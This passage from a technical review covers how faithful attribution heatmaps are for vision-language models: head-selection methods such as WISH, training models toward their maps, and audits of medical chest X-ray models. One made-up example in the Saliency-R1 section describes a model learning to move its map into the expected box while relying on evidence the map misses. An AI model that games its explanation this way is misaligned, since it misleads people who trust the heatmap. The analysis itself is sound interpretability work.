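The method needs only the probabilities of "yes" and "no", so it can run on closed models if the provider reports those probabilities. The paper demonstrates this on GPT-6 Sol, which Franzen (2026) describes in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* as a mid-priced model for common business tasks. The query was "a truck number 14 on a snow bank". The photo contained two trucks in the same rows, and the 8-by-8 map marked both. Combining several grids, which took 58 calls to the model, narrowed the map to the truck in the query. These maps are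 illustrative examples, and the paper does not report results from either test for GPT-6 Sol.

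## Choosing which attention heads to read: WISH and other methods rebuilt for these models

In the *AnswerMap* tests, deleting the regions that attention marked often did little more damage than deleting random ones. But attention maps usually average many heads. A VLM with 8 billion parameters has roughly a thousand heads, and most may have little to do with any given word. If 50 heads attend mainly to the dog in an image and 950 to an attention sink, the average mostly shows the sink. The strongest argument for internal signals is that they can give a faithful map if the software first picks the heads that mattered for the word.

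### One map for each word

The token activation map (TAM) uses only the image patches' vectors from the language model's last layer, not attention heads. It estimates how much of the map comes from earlier words and subtracts that part, so that the map for "horse" doesn't mark the woman in "A woman leads a horse". A filter then removes isolated specks. TAM is fast because it needs no gradients, but it can miss evidence that the model picked up in a middle layer. It also ranked barely above random maps in Ky and colleagues' comparison by synergistic faithfulness.

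DEX-AR, which Walid Bousselham and colleagues presented in 2026, computes how much the word's score would rise if each head attended more to each patch. It adds up these gradients over all heads and layers, giving more weight to heads whose image gradients are strong compared with their text gradients. This weight is a rule of thumb and doesn't measure how much the head contributed to the word.

### How WISH picks its heads

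WISH (Word-Informed Selection of Heads), from November 2026, is designed to measure that contribution. Two of DEX-AR's four authors also worked on it. Wahba and colleagues use the logit lens, as Mann and colleagues did, to get a raw score $o^\ell(y)$ for how strongly layer $\ell$ favours the word $y$.

Suppose one head in that layer can't attend to a set $R$ of image patches. Its weights on those patches become zero, and its weights on all other tokens grow proportionally until they sum to one. The head's importance is the resulting drop in the word's score, $\Delta(R)$.

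Blocking a thousand heads one by one for every word is slow, so WISH estimates the drop from gradients. Let $A_j$ be the head's attention weight on token $j$, let $G_j = \partial o^\ell(y)/\partial A_j$ be the effect of a small increase in that weight, and let $\bar G = \sum_k A_k G_k$ be the average effect over all image and text tokens, weighted by attention. The first-order estimate is

$$\Delta(R) \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in R} A_j\,(G_j - \bar G)}{1 - \sum_{j \in R} A_j}.$$

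Subtracting $\bar G$ and dividing by the remaining weight account for the attention that moves to other tokens. Here is an example for the word "sheep", with $\bar G = 1.4$:

| Token | Attention $A_j$ | Gradient $G_j$ | $A_j(G_j - \bar G)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep patch | 0.3 | 4 | 0.78 |
| Grass patch | 0.2 | 1 | −0.08 |
| Text | 0.5 | 0 | −0.70 |

WISH blocks only the patches with positive values, because a head that helps on the object and hurts on the background could otherwise score close to zero. In this example, it blocks only the sheep patch, and the head scores 0.78/0.7 = 1.11.

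WISH then sorts the heads by score. The scores usually fall steeply at first and then level off, and WISH cuts the list at the bend. To find the bend, the software rescales ranks and scores from 0 to 1, draws a straight line from the first head to the last, and picks the point farthest below the line. For "sheep" in one of LLaVA-1.5's captions, this kept 71 of 1,024 heads.

WISH then takes a map of positive gradients from each selected head. A median filter replaces each value in the map with the median of its 3-by-3 neighbourhood, which removes isolated spikes. Finally, WISH combines the maps by taking a weighted median across the heads, with higher-ranked heads counting more.

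WISH chooses heads by their contribution, but in this last stage Wahba and colleagues draw the map from gradients without attention weights, to keep attention sinks out of it. The map therefore shows where more attention would have raised the score, not where the head's actual attention raised it. If the head above also had a patch with a gradient of 5 and an attention weight of 0.001, that patch would be the reddest on its unfiltered map, although blocking the head's attention to it would hardly change the score.

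### What the heads and maps show on six models

To test the selection, Wahba and colleagues blocked all the selected heads at once from attending to the image at the position where the model predicts the word. The word's log-probability fell on average by 0.21 to 0.88 on PASCAL VOC, a set of photos with outlined objects, and by 0.53 to 1.75 on COCO, depending on the model. A drop of 0.88 cuts a probability to about 41% of its original value. Blocking the same number of random heads changed the log-probability by at most 0.04.

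Heads chosen by DEX-AR's weights had about two thirds of the effect of those chosen by WISH. Heads chosen by the other criteria had at most 37% of WISH's effect, even for the two criteria that used the object's true outline to find heads with well-placed attention or gradients. A head's map can therefore match the object well even when the head has little influence on the word.

That experiment tests the heads, not the heatmap. The best evidence for the heatmap comes from redrawing it with different sets of heads and changing nothing else. In the table, deletion is the average drop in the word's log-probability as the highest-ranked parts of the image are removed, so a larger drop is better.

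| Heads used for the map (PASCAL VOC, average of six models) | Deletion | IoU with the object (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by WISH | 2.21 | 36.6 |
| The 64 with the highest scores | 2.21 | 36.7 |
| All with positive scores | 1.76 | 26.5 |
| Random, same number as WISH | 1.05 | 17.4 |

Choosing heads clearly helps. The adaptive cutoff does no better than always taking the best 64 heads, but it avoids the need to tune that number. The median filter mostly improves the map's localization. Without it, IoU falls by 7.9 points, more than a fifth, while the deletion score falls by only 0.18, or 8%.

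Wahba and colleagues also compared WISH with other methods on four datasets. WISH beat both TAM and DEX-AR in 40 of 48 deletion and insertion comparisons. DEX-AR had better deletion scores on three models for ImageNet, where the model names a single object. WISH did worst on GLM-4.6V-Flash with questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photos. Its deletion score there was 1.11, against 1.24 for DEX-AR, 1.26 for gradient-weighted attention and 1.32 for Grad-CAM. This loss matters because many people use these models to answer questions.

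In the segmentation tests, WISH had the highest IoU on all six models for PASCAL VOC and on five for COCO. It did less well on the share of the map's total value that falls inside the object. With LLaVA-1.5 on PASCAL VOC, for example, this share was 51.0% for WISH and 57.2% for TAM. WISH covers more of the object but also extends past its edges.

A comparison with EAGLE, a method by Ruoyu Chen and colleagues, is less favorable. EAGLE searches, without using the model's internal signals, for image regions that raise the word's probability when only they are visible and lower it when they are missing. The test used 150 PASCAL VOC photos. Insertion here measures how far the word's log-probability stays below its original level as parts of the image are restored, so lower is better.

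| | Peak inside the object (%), EAGLE / WISH | Insertion, EAGLE / WISH | Deletion, EAGLE / WISH |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.3 / 75.5 | 0.18 / 0.33 | 1.45 / 2.99 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.1 / 38.5 | 0.33 / 0.55 | 1.57 / 1.76 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73.0 / 21.6 | 0.46 / 0.68 | 1.27 / 1.13 |

EAGLE scored best on the insertion test for all six models, and WISH scored best on the deletion test for five. EAGLE takes about three minutes per word because it runs the model some 4,000 times, while WISH takes less than a tenth of a second. But on the four newest models, the reddest point of WISH's map was inside the object for only 22% to 39% of the words, which is a problem for anyone who looks there first.

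It's also unclear whether WISH scores heads by the right quantity. Its estimates rank heads almost exactly as real knockouts do (median rank correlation of at least 0.999 on each model), but both measure the word's score at the head's own layer. When Wahba and colleagues instead ranked heads by their effect on the model's final output, the maps' IoU fell by 7.8 to 16.1 points.

A faithful map has to explain the final output, so this result is awkward. One possible reason is that later layers compensate for a single blocked head, in which case the head's effect on the output would be a poor measure of what it contributed. But IoU measures only location, so it can't show which ranking gives more faithful maps.

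### Heads that find the object

Some heads seem to do the same job for many images. In *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that locate the object a phrase refers to. They gave models phrases such as "the brown dog" and asked for the coordinates of a box around the object. For each head, they summed the attention from the answer's tokens to the patches inside the correct box, then averaged over 200 examples. They call the highest-scoring heads visual retrieval heads.

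They then switched off the top 20 heads, which are 1.7% to 2.6% of the total in the four models they studied most closely. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is at least 0.5.

| Correct boxes on RefCOCO (%) | All heads on | 20 random heads off | 20 retrieval heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2 | 86.1 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3 | 91.1 | 20.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 93.6 | 92.5 | 8.8 |
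| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 88.9 | 32.1 |

The models nearly always still wrote a valid box but put it in the wrong place, so the damage was specific to finding the object. This held for all eleven models tested. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all 20 heads are in layers 14 to 19 of 28, which supports the objection that TAM's last layer comes too late. It also suggests using random heads from those same layers as a stricter control.

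The heads matter for other tasks too. Switching off the same 20 heads lowered the four models' scores by 9 to 41 percentage points on seven benchmarks covering attributes, counting, spatial questions and visual mathematics. Switching off random heads produced changes ranging from a 4.6-point loss to a 3.4-point gain. Switching off heads that an earlier method had picked for their spatially concentrated attention lowered scores much less, which is consistent with Mann and colleagues' finding that sharp attention is a weak indicator of correctness.

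These results can be reconciled with those for WISH, where heads with well-placed attention had at most 37% of the effect of the heads WISH chose. That can still be far more than the effect of random heads. The tasks also differ, since writing coordinates depends on location more than writing "sheep" does. The methods differ too, as Park and colleagues set a head's whole output to zero, whereas Wahba and colleagues blocked only its attention to the image.

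A heatmap of these 20 heads' attention would be easy to make. Five to ten annotated examples are enough to find nearly the same heads, and in sample maps they concentrate on the right object. However, Park and colleagues chose the heads because their attention falls inside boxes drawn by people, so the maps are expected to match such boxes. The better evidence that the maps are faithful is the heads' effect on the answer. Even so, Park and colleagues note that attention mainly shows where the model gets information, not what information it gets there.

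### Training the model towards its map

All these methods leave the model as it is. *Saliency-R1*, from April 2026, instead trains the model so that its map lands in the right place. Training needs a map that is cheap to compute, so the method counts only what each token adds to the word's score directly. For token $p$, this contribution is

$$c_p = \sum_{\text{layers } l}\ \sum_{\text{heads } j} \alpha^l_{j,p}\, W^l_{o,j} W^l_{v,j}\, h^{l-1}_p\, E_u.$$

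Here $\alpha^l_{j,p}$ is the attention weight on the token, $h^{l-1}_p$ is its vector, the two matrices $W$ turn that vector into what the head passes on, and $E_u$ converts the result into a score for each possible word. The heatmap shows the positive contributions of the image patches. It leaves out evidence that reaches the answer through other tokens or the MLPs. The paper acknowledges that other methods may be more faithful and says that speed was also a consideration.

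The map still did well on Qwen2.5-VL-3B before any of this training. The table gives the log-likelihood of the model's own caption after removing or restoring the highest-scored pixels, scaled so that a blank image scores 0 and the intact image scores 100.

| COCO photos | 5% removed (lower is better) | 30% removed (lower is better) | 15% restored (higher is better) | 30% restored (higher is better) |
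|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-R1's map | 71.0 | 50.3 | 14.4 | 45.2 |
| AttnLRP | 76.4 | 52.9 | 12.1 | 45.7 |
| TAM | 83.9 | 73.3 | 23.5 | 45.2 |
| Attention rollout | 84.8 | 58.5 | 0.0 | 38.4 |
| Raw attention | 84.4 | 73.5 | −0.1 | 16.0 |

Saliency-R1's map was best at finding pixels whose removal hurts the model's output (the deletion test), while TAM was clearly better when 15% of the pixels were restored (the insertion test). On another dataset, GranDf, AttnLRP scored best on the deletion test at 30%, and TAM scored best on all the insertion tests.

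The researchers trained the model on 8,080 questions with boxes around the relevant evidence. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they build the map by combining attention from the reasoning to the image with attention from the answer to the reasoning. The model generates eight responses per question, and training favours those with above-average rewards. The reward adds up points for a correct answer, the right format and the share of the map inside the box.

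According to the paper, this share will be low if the answer bypasses the written reasoning. But the share doesn't depend on the map's total, so even if almost nothing passes from the image through the reasoning to the answer, the little that does can still fall inside the box and earn the full reward.

After training, the map of the 7-billion-parameter model peaked inside the box for 38.6% of test questions, up from 24.5% for the original model. A version trained without the map reward reached 32.6%. The peak moved, but training can move it in two very different ways:

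| | Drop from covering the box | Drop from covering everything else | Share of map inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2 | 0.6 | 25% |
| The model now relies on the box | 0.6 | 0.2 | 75% |
| Only the map has moved | 0.2 | 0.6 | 75% |

In this made-up example, both trained models earn the same reward. In the middle row, the explanation was faithful before training and still is, but the model has changed so that its explanation matches what people expect. In the last row, the model has learned to route direct contributions through the box and send other evidence along paths that the map leaves out. That explanation is less faithful than the original, though a user would probably prefer it.

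At least some of the change in *Saliency-R1* seems to be real. The paper reports that noise inside the boxes reduced the trained model's accuracy more than the original model's. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the map reward, because the trained model had also gone through other training.

A version rewarded only for its map provides a better clue. It averaged 68.0% on nine benchmarks, compared with 67.1% for one rewarded only for correct answers and format. It's hard to see why changing only the map would help a model answer questions. But about two thirds of that lead comes from SalBench, a test of spotting the odd one out, where looking in the right place is most of the task.

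The paper ran the deletion and insertion tests only on the untrained model. Running them before and after training, with and without the map reward, would show whether the maps became more faithful. *NAS-PO* comes closer to testing this. It measured how much the answers depended on the attended patches, and found that they depended more on them when training also shaped attention.

*Decompose, Look, and Reason*, also from April 2026, has the largest effect of this kind. Its model writes down something to check, such as the colour of a sign. A small added module then uses that text to attend to the image and inserts a set of vectors into the model's sequence, and the model continues reasoning from there. When the answer is correct, training gives an extra reward if the module's attention resembles a map from a different, frozen VLM, so the module partly learns to imitate an explanation of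 another model.

Masking the most attended regions of large photos reduced this model's accuracy nearly eight times as much as masking random ones, so the module evidently finds the evidence. But any model that needs to read a sign will fail once the only sign in the photo is masked, whatever its attention was like. A tester could mask the same regions for the model as it was before training. If its accuracy fell just as much, the training would have improved the map of where the evidence is without making the model depend more on that evidence.

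## An audit of heatmaps from medical models on chest X-rays

Most tests of chest X-ray heatmaps compare the heatmap with a region that a radiologist marked, and most tests of whether a model uses the image change the X-ray without involving a heatmap. In *Attention Without Grounding*, published in July 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan ran both kinds of test on the same models. They consider a heatmap faithful only if the model uses the image and the heatmap is high where covering the image changes the answer. They conclude that no VLM they tested meets both conditions.

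Without the first condition, a model that ignores the X-ray could pass. Covering a patch may still shift its output slightly, and those shifts may happen to match its attention.

### The models

Sadanandan and Behzadan mainly audited MedGemma-4B, Google's open medical VLM with 4 billion parameters. They tested the original and two versions fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's weights and trains small extra matrices beside them. The targeted version has these matrices in layers 15 to 19, and the full version has them in all 34 layers.

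The purpose of the fine-tuning was to stop the model from changing its answer when someone rephrases the question. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, measured the model's preference for "Yes" as a margin:

$$m = \log p(\text{Yes}) - \log p(\text{No})$$

On one X-ray, rewording the question changed the model's answer from a clear "Yes" to a narrow "No". The margin was 8.75 for "Is there pleural effusion?" (fluid around the lung) and −0.625 for "Is pleural fluid present?". Training on pairs of paraphrases reduced such flips from 14.6% to 4.4%. When the training rewarded only consistency, the model learned to answer "Yes" to every question, so the final version of the training also rewards correct answers.

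A model may answer consistently because it relies less on the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) used *PSF-Med*, their benchmark of rephrased questions, to compare MedGemma-4B with the 27-billion-parameter version. On questions about whether a finding is present, rephrasing changed the larger model's answer 9.4% of the time and the smaller model's 18.2%. But the larger model gave the same answer with a blank image as with the X-ray 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller one.

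The audit includes three other VLMs: LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model with 7 billion parameters; Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose model; and CheXagent, a small model specialised in chest X-rays. It also uses Grad-CAM heatmaps from two ordinary X-ray classifiers, a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-50, as positive controls. If the classifiers' maps pass a test that the VLMs' maps fail, the test probably works.

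### Boxes from PadChest

The first test used 637 X-rays from PadChest on which radiologists had drawn a box around the finding. Sadanandan and Behzadan took MedGemma's attention from the last text token to the 256 image tokens, averaged it over heads and over layers 10 to 20, and kept the top tenth of the map. They measured how much of the box this area covered. For comparison, they did the same with boxes in the wrong place.

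| Box | Average share covered, original MedGemma |
|---|---|
| Around the finding | 0.037 |
| Shifted | 0.042 |
| Random, of a different size | 0.048 |
| Random, far from the finding | 0.052 |

The true box had the lowest coverage, but its 95% confidence interval, 0.031 to 0.044, includes the value for the shifted box. The safer conclusion is that attention did not favour the finding over other places. Both fine-tuned versions and each of nine groups of layers showed the same pattern.

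All four figures are also lower than the 0.10 or so expected if the top tenth of the map were scattered at random. The top tenth must lie mostly outside both the findings and the control boxes, perhaps at the edge of the X-ray, since a box that has to fit inside the image rarely reaches the corners. *Seeing the Trees for the Forest* reports a related problem in other chest X-ray VLMs, where background tokens have unusually large vectors and draw attention away from the disease.

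Measured coverage seems to depend on details of the measurement. In *PSF-Med*, coverage on 200 PadChest images was 8.4% for questions on which the answer flipped and 14.2% for those on which it didn't, both well above 3.7%. *PSF-Med* defines coverage in one place as the share of the attention inside the box and in another as the share of the box that the attention covers, which may account for some of the difference.

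### Outlines from CheXlocalize

The second test used 643 cases from CheXlocalize, with radiologists' outlines of ten findings. It measured how often the map's peak fell inside the outline, what share of the map's total value lay inside it, and how well the map ranked pixels inside the outline above those outside (pixel average precision, where 1 is perfect). Sadanandan and Behzadan also calculated each score after a shuffle that broke the link between map and outline.

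As their main result, they report that no VLM's map put more than 22% of its total saliency inside the outline. The classifier controls are meant to show that better results are possible, but the published figures for a classifier are similar to MedGemma's. The MedGemma rows below are for the targeted version. Winsor-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that combines several layers.

| Map | Peak inside outline (%) | Lead over shuffled (points) | Share of map inside outline | Pixel precision, lead over shuffled |
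|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, classifier | 37.5 | 12.5 | 0.209 | 0.074 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, MedGemma | 39.7 | 17.1 | 0.176 | 0.103 |
| Raw attention, MedGemma | 21.0 | 12.0 | 0.189 | 0.107 |
| Winsor-CAM, MedGemma | 7.9 | −0.2 | 0.099 | 0.010 |
| Attention rollout, MedGemma | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.073 | about 0 |

The classifier is also under the 22% ceiling. Full fine-tuning raised the hit rate of MedGemma's raw attention from 7.2% to 42.9% and left the share inside the outline at 0.214, so the fine-tuned version beats the classifier on both scores. Yet according to the published table's caption, the classifiers beat shuffled maps by more than the VLMs do. For the classifier in the first row, that is wrong on pixel precision, and on peaks it is wrong for gradient-weighted attention.

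Sadanandan and Behzadan also stress that both classifiers beat shuffled maps with high statistical confidence. The best VLM map, gradient-weighted attention on the fully fine-tuned MedGemma, did too. It was significantly better than shuffled maps on at least one score for eight of the ten findings, and the other two had only eight cases and one case.

After the shuffle, the classifier's peak still landed inside an outline 25% of the time, so two thirds of its hits may reflect only where chest findings usually are. Similarly, 13% of the targeted version's attention still fell inside the outlines after the shuffle, compared with 18.9% before.

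Classifiers with Grad-CAM are a weak standard for comparison. Chapagai and colleagues found that the peak of their DenseNet's map fell inside the annotated region for 54.1% of all 827 annotated findings from CheXpert, the collection behind CheXlocalize, but for only 32.7% on VinDr-CXR, a collection from Hanoi. The peak fell inside the region more often when the classifier had detected the finding (68.7% on CheXpert). Including findings that a model missed will therefore make its maps look worse, whether the model is a classifier or a VLM.

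Some of the maps fail badly. Qwen3-VL's attention never peaked inside an outline, and LLaVA-RAD's did so in 0.2% of cases. On the same model, rollout had a hit rate of 0.3% and gradient-weighted attention had one of 39.7%. A doctor who sees an attention map therefore can't tell how well it locates findings without knowing which formula produced it.

Other evidence on location is mixed. *How Do Medical MLLMs Fail?* (2026) found that the attention of every medical VLM it tested matched annotated regions less well on medical images than on everyday photos. The general-purpose LLaVA-1.5 also failed to find the relevant regions in medical images, so the problem isn't limited to models with medical training. By contrast, the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), written by the model's developer, reports that the radiology model's attribution falls on the clinically relevant region in 90.2%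 of cases from MS-CXR, a set of X-rays with radiologists' boxes. The report rejects IoU as a measure because a model can attend to the right region without tracing its exact boundary. This objection is reasonable, but a looser standard makes a control with misplaced boxes more important, since attribution can easily fall in a large region by chance.

### Covering one patch at a time

The third test comes closest to measuring faithfulness. Sadanandan and Behzadan made an occlusion map of each PadChest X-ray by covering each patch of a 16-by-16 grid in turn with flat grey and recording how much the margin fell. For Qwen3-VL, they used an 8-by-8 grid to save memory. They then compared the occlusion map with the attention map using Spearman's $\rho$, which is 1 if the two maps rank the patches in the same order, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

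| Model | $\rho$ | Occlusion map inside the box | Attention inside the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, original | −0.098 | 0.148 | 0.087 |
| MedGemma, targeted | −0.050 | 0.147 | 0.085 |
| MedGemma, full | −0.168 | 0.180 | 0.091 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −0.117 | 0.031 | 0.198 |
| LLaVA-RAD | +0.137 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

The second and third columns of numbers give the share of each map inside the radiologist's box. MedGemma's answers depended on the boxed region more than its attention suggested, while Qwen3-VL's depended on it less. A fifth of Qwen3-VL's attention was inside the box, which would look reassuring on a heatmap, but only 3% of its occlusion map was.

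Results on two datasets indicate that MedGemma's attention barely predicts which single patches matter. Sadanandan and Behzadan go further and say that attention "anti-correlates" with causal importance. The confidence intervals for MedGemma and Qwen3-VL exclude zero, but even a correlation of −0.168 means that one ranking accounts for less than 3% of the variation in the other. On 300 questions from VinDr-CXR, the correlations for the three MedGemma versions were slightly positive, at 0.061, 0.061 and 0.053, and Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that the sign depends on the dataset.

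The negative correlations on PadChest are not just an effect of the minus signs in the occlusion map. If a patch supports "No", covering it raises the yes-minus-no margin, and the patch ranks at the bottom of the occlusion map even if it mattered a great deal. Using the absolute size of the change avoids this, but the correlations became more negative:

| Map (correlation with absolute change) | Original | Targeted | Full |
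|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.263 | −0.202 | −0.253 |
| Attention rollout | −0.257 | −0.178 | −0.238 |
| Attention times gradient | −0.243 | −0.189 | −0.258 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.276 | −0.208 | −0.281 |
| Winsor-CAM | −0.059 | +0.052 | +0.040 |
| RISE | +0.010 | +0.009 | +0.009 |

This is the best evidence in the audit that something is systematically wrong with the maps on PadChest, and it isn't confined to attention.

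### What the correlation can miss

A rank correlation over 256 patches gives every patch equal weight, but a person looking at a heatmap mainly sees the few red ones. Suppose an answer depends on ten patches, and a heatmap ranks those ten at the top and orders the other 246 at random. Most people would call this an excellent map, but its expected $\rho$ is only 0.11. If ten attention sinks instead rank highest in attention and lowest in effect, and everything else is random, the expected $\rho$ is −0.11, slightly below the figure for the original MedGemma. A handful of sinks could therefore produce a modest negative correlation.

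Covering a single patch is also a poor way to find evidence that fills a large area. One patch is 0.4% of the image, while an enlarged heart may extend over dozens, so each patch can score near zero even if the model relies entirely on the heart. Sadanandan and Behzadan mention the opposite problem, findings smaller than a patch.

A grey square changes a dark lung or a black margin much more than it changes grey tissue, so the occlusion map may partly show where grey stands out. Integrated gradients with the usual black baseline does nearly the reverse, because it gives black pixels a score of zero. If the audit used that baseline, this difference could explain part of the −0.28. Sadanandan and Behzadan found no positive correlation with any other fill they tried, which supports the negative sign on PadChest. They therefore call their reported value a lower bound, but the sign alone isn't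 enough to establish that.

It would help to know how well two occlusion maps of the same X-ray agree when one uses grey and the other uses blur. If they agreed only weakly, no heatmap could correlate strongly with either. The RISE maps were almost uniform, which Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute to the models barely responding to random masking. This is weak evidence that single-patch effects are small.

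The classifiers should have provided another reference point. A diagram in the audit describes them as passing all three tests, but it gives no correlation between their Grad-CAM maps and an occlusion map. Without that number, it is unclear what $\rho$ to expect from a good heatmap.

The audit includes insertion and deletion tests, which give more weight to the top of the ranking than $\rho$ does. The DenseNet's insertion score was 0.690, compared with 0.666 for a random order. This difference of 0.024 was statistically clear, but the effects for the five VLMs (the three MedGemma versions, LLaVA-RAD and Qwen3-VL) also ranged up to 0.024 in size. These differences are too small to support the claim that classifier maps are faithful and VLM maps are not.

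Wrong answers may also have lowered the scores. Each of these X-rays has a box around a finding, so the right answer to a question about that finding is "Yes". A model that misses the finding wouldn't be expected to rely on the boxed area, and the audit doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. On PadChest questions in *PSF-Med*, which cover many more images, accuracy was 59.0% for the original MedGemma, 82.1% for the targeted version and 40.0% for the full one. The targeted version, the most accurate, also had the correlation closest to zero.

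### Whether each model used the image

LLaVA-RAD shows why the audit needs its first condition. It has the only positive correlation on PadChest, but its answers are almost always the same without the image, so its attention map doesn't explain them. *PSF-Med* also reports that the model leans so heavily towards "Yes" on PadChest that its accuracy there isn't worth listing.

In a diagram that combines the two conditions, however, Sadanandan and Behzadan measure image use by the share of the occlusion map inside the radiologist's box. The share can't measure image use, because a model could depend completely on a hospital's label in the corner of the X-ray and have a share of zero. LLaVA-RAD's share of 0.005 looks like a sign that the model doesn't use the image only because the text-only test also suggests this. Qwen3-VL's share is also very low, at 0.031, yet Sadanandan and Behzadan count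 it among the models that use the image. The average size of the change in the margin over the whole X-ray would be a better measure.

A model can also use an X-ray without locating anything in it. In *Do Clinical VLMs Need Dense Visual Tokens?*, Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout built their own version of LLaVA-RAD for writing radiology reports and averaged its 1,369 image tokens into one. The reports were as good as before. Each token contains information from the rest of the image, so the average can still indicate fluid around a lung. But attention over a single token can't show a location, and a heatmap over the original 1,369 tokens may show distinctions that the language model doesn't need.

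There is stronger evidence that MedGemma uses the image. In *PSF-Med*, showing the 4-billion-parameter model another patient's X-ray changed 30.8% of its answers. Lotfinia and colleagues found that a later version, MedGemma-1.5, responded to whether the new X-ray had the finding. Fine-tuning may have weakened the model's dependence on the image. Sadanandan and Behzadan report that the full version gives the same answer without the image up to 77.9% of the time.

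### Covering the whole finding

CheXagent doesn't give access to the attention between text and image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan couldn't draw the same map for it. They covered the radiologist's entire box in one test and a random region of the same size in another, and compared how far the margin fell. This tests the model rather than a heatmap, but it avoids the problem of covering only one patch of a large finding.

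On VinDr-CXR, covering the box lowered the margin by 0.568 more than covering the random region, a factor of about 1.8 in the odds. When the regions were blurred instead of covered in grey, the difference grew to 0.692, or a factor of 2, so the grey square did not cause the effect. On PadChest the difference was only 0.038, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.025 to 0.100, so there was no clear difference between covering the box and covering the random region.

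Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that CheXagent relies on the marked region only where the annotation style matches what it has learned. They don't test this, and the two datasets also come from different hospitals and cover different findings. Whatever the reason, CheXagent's result on one dataset wouldn't have predicted its result on the other. A hospital that wants to know whether a model relies on the visible disease would have to test the model on its own X-rays.

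The audit leaves open whether models built to locate findings would do better. *Learning Entity-Informed Token Weights for Local Vision-Language Pretraining in Chest X-rays* (2026) offers some evidence. It tested nine medical models on MS-CXR by showing them only the diseased region and then removing that region, and averaged the two results into one score. For pneumothorax, most of the models scored below 0.200. The paper's own model, CheXLoc, scored 0.377, although it was trained only on X-rays and reports, with no marked regions. MAIRA-2, which was trained with marked regions, scored best for fluid around the lung, lung opacity and edema, but CheXLoc was within 0.041 of it on all three. Training with marked regions may therefore help a model rely on the disease, but a model can also learn to do so without them.

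## A chest X-ray benchmark of cases where the marked region drives the answer

In overlap tests, such as those in the audit by Sadanandan and Behzadan, a faithful heatmap scores badly if the model relied on something outside the radiologist's box. A benchmark can reduce this problem by keeping only cases where the boxed area affected the model's answer. Guangzhi Xiong and colleagues built such a benchmark, MedGround-Bench, in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (May 2026).

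### Three filters

Xiong and colleagues started with 6,170 questions about findings that experts had marked with boxes. The X-rays came from three collections: ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. Six open VLMs had to say whether there was evidence of the finding in the image, and the right answer was always "Yes". For each model, a question stays in the benchmark only if it passes three filters:

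1. The model answers "Yes" for the original X-ray.
2. The answer changes to "No" when software edits the finding out of the box.
3. The answer stays "Yes" when the software edits everything outside the box instead. The team ran this edit twice, once to remove the finding in question and once to remove any abnormality, and the answer has to survive both.

Annotation alone can't tell the following four models apart, because they all answer correctly and the box is in the same place for each.

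| What the model relies on | Original | Box edited | Background edited | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finding in the box | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing (it always answers "Yes") | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A label in the corner, which the background edit removes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Whether the picture looks untouched | Yes | No | No | No |

The filters also remove many questions with redundant evidence. If a second piece of evidence outside the box is enough to answer the question, editing the box doesn't change the answer, so the filters remove the question.

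*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) introduced the editing software. It uses a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise in small steps. A text prompt such as "No pneumothorax" steers these steps inside an "edit" mask. The rest of the picture can also change slightly to avoid a visible seam, except inside a "keep" mask, where the software restores the original at every step. The result looks like a real X-ray, so the vision-language model's answer is less likely to change just because the image looks unnatural, as it might if a grey square covered the region.

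The keep mask matters because the diffusion model has learned that collapsed lungs and chest drains often appear together, and it may remove both when asked to remove one. Xiong and colleagues mention only an edit mask. If a drain in the box disappears along with the pneumothorax, a model that relied on the drain can pass all three filters. The box then marks the right place, but the model was using the drain as evidence rather than the disease. Xiong and colleagues also do not report having radiologists check the edited X-rays.

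The filters kept 1,880 one-word answers and 2,060 answers with step-by-step reasoning, or 3,940 samples in all. The same question can appear up to twelve times, once for each combination of model and answer type.

### How MedFocus finds a region

Xiong and colleagues tested 11 existing attribution methods on these samples, along with their own, MedFocus. MedFocus is a kind of occlusion that covers anatomical regions instead of small squares. It uses 11 regions, including each lung, the outline of the heart and each collarbone, and also tries four pairs, such as both lungs together.

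To find the regions on a new X-ray, the software starts from a normal one on which they are already marked. It treats brightness as sand and looks for the cheapest way to move the sand from the old picture's pattern to the new one's, a technique called unbalanced optimal transport:

$$T^* = \arg\min_{T \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} T_{ij} + \lambda_1\, \mathrm{KL}(T\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda_2\, \mathrm{KL}(T^\top\mathbf{1}\,\|\,\mu_{\text{new}})$$

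Here $T_{ij}$ is the amount of sand that moves from pixel $i$ of the reference to pixel $j$ of the new X-ray, $C_{ij}$ is the squared distance between them, and $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ and $\mu_{\text{new}}$ are the two brightness patterns. The KL terms penalise a mismatch in the total amounts but still allow it, because disease can make part of a chest brighter or darker than normal. The area of the new X-ray where most of the sand from the reference's left lung lands is labelled as the left lung. MedSAM, a program that outlines structures in medical images, then cleans up the borders.

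MedFocus puts a black box over one region or pair $c$ at a time and runs the model on the masked image $\tilde x_c$. It holds the original answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to question $q$ fixed and adds up the drops in log-probability:

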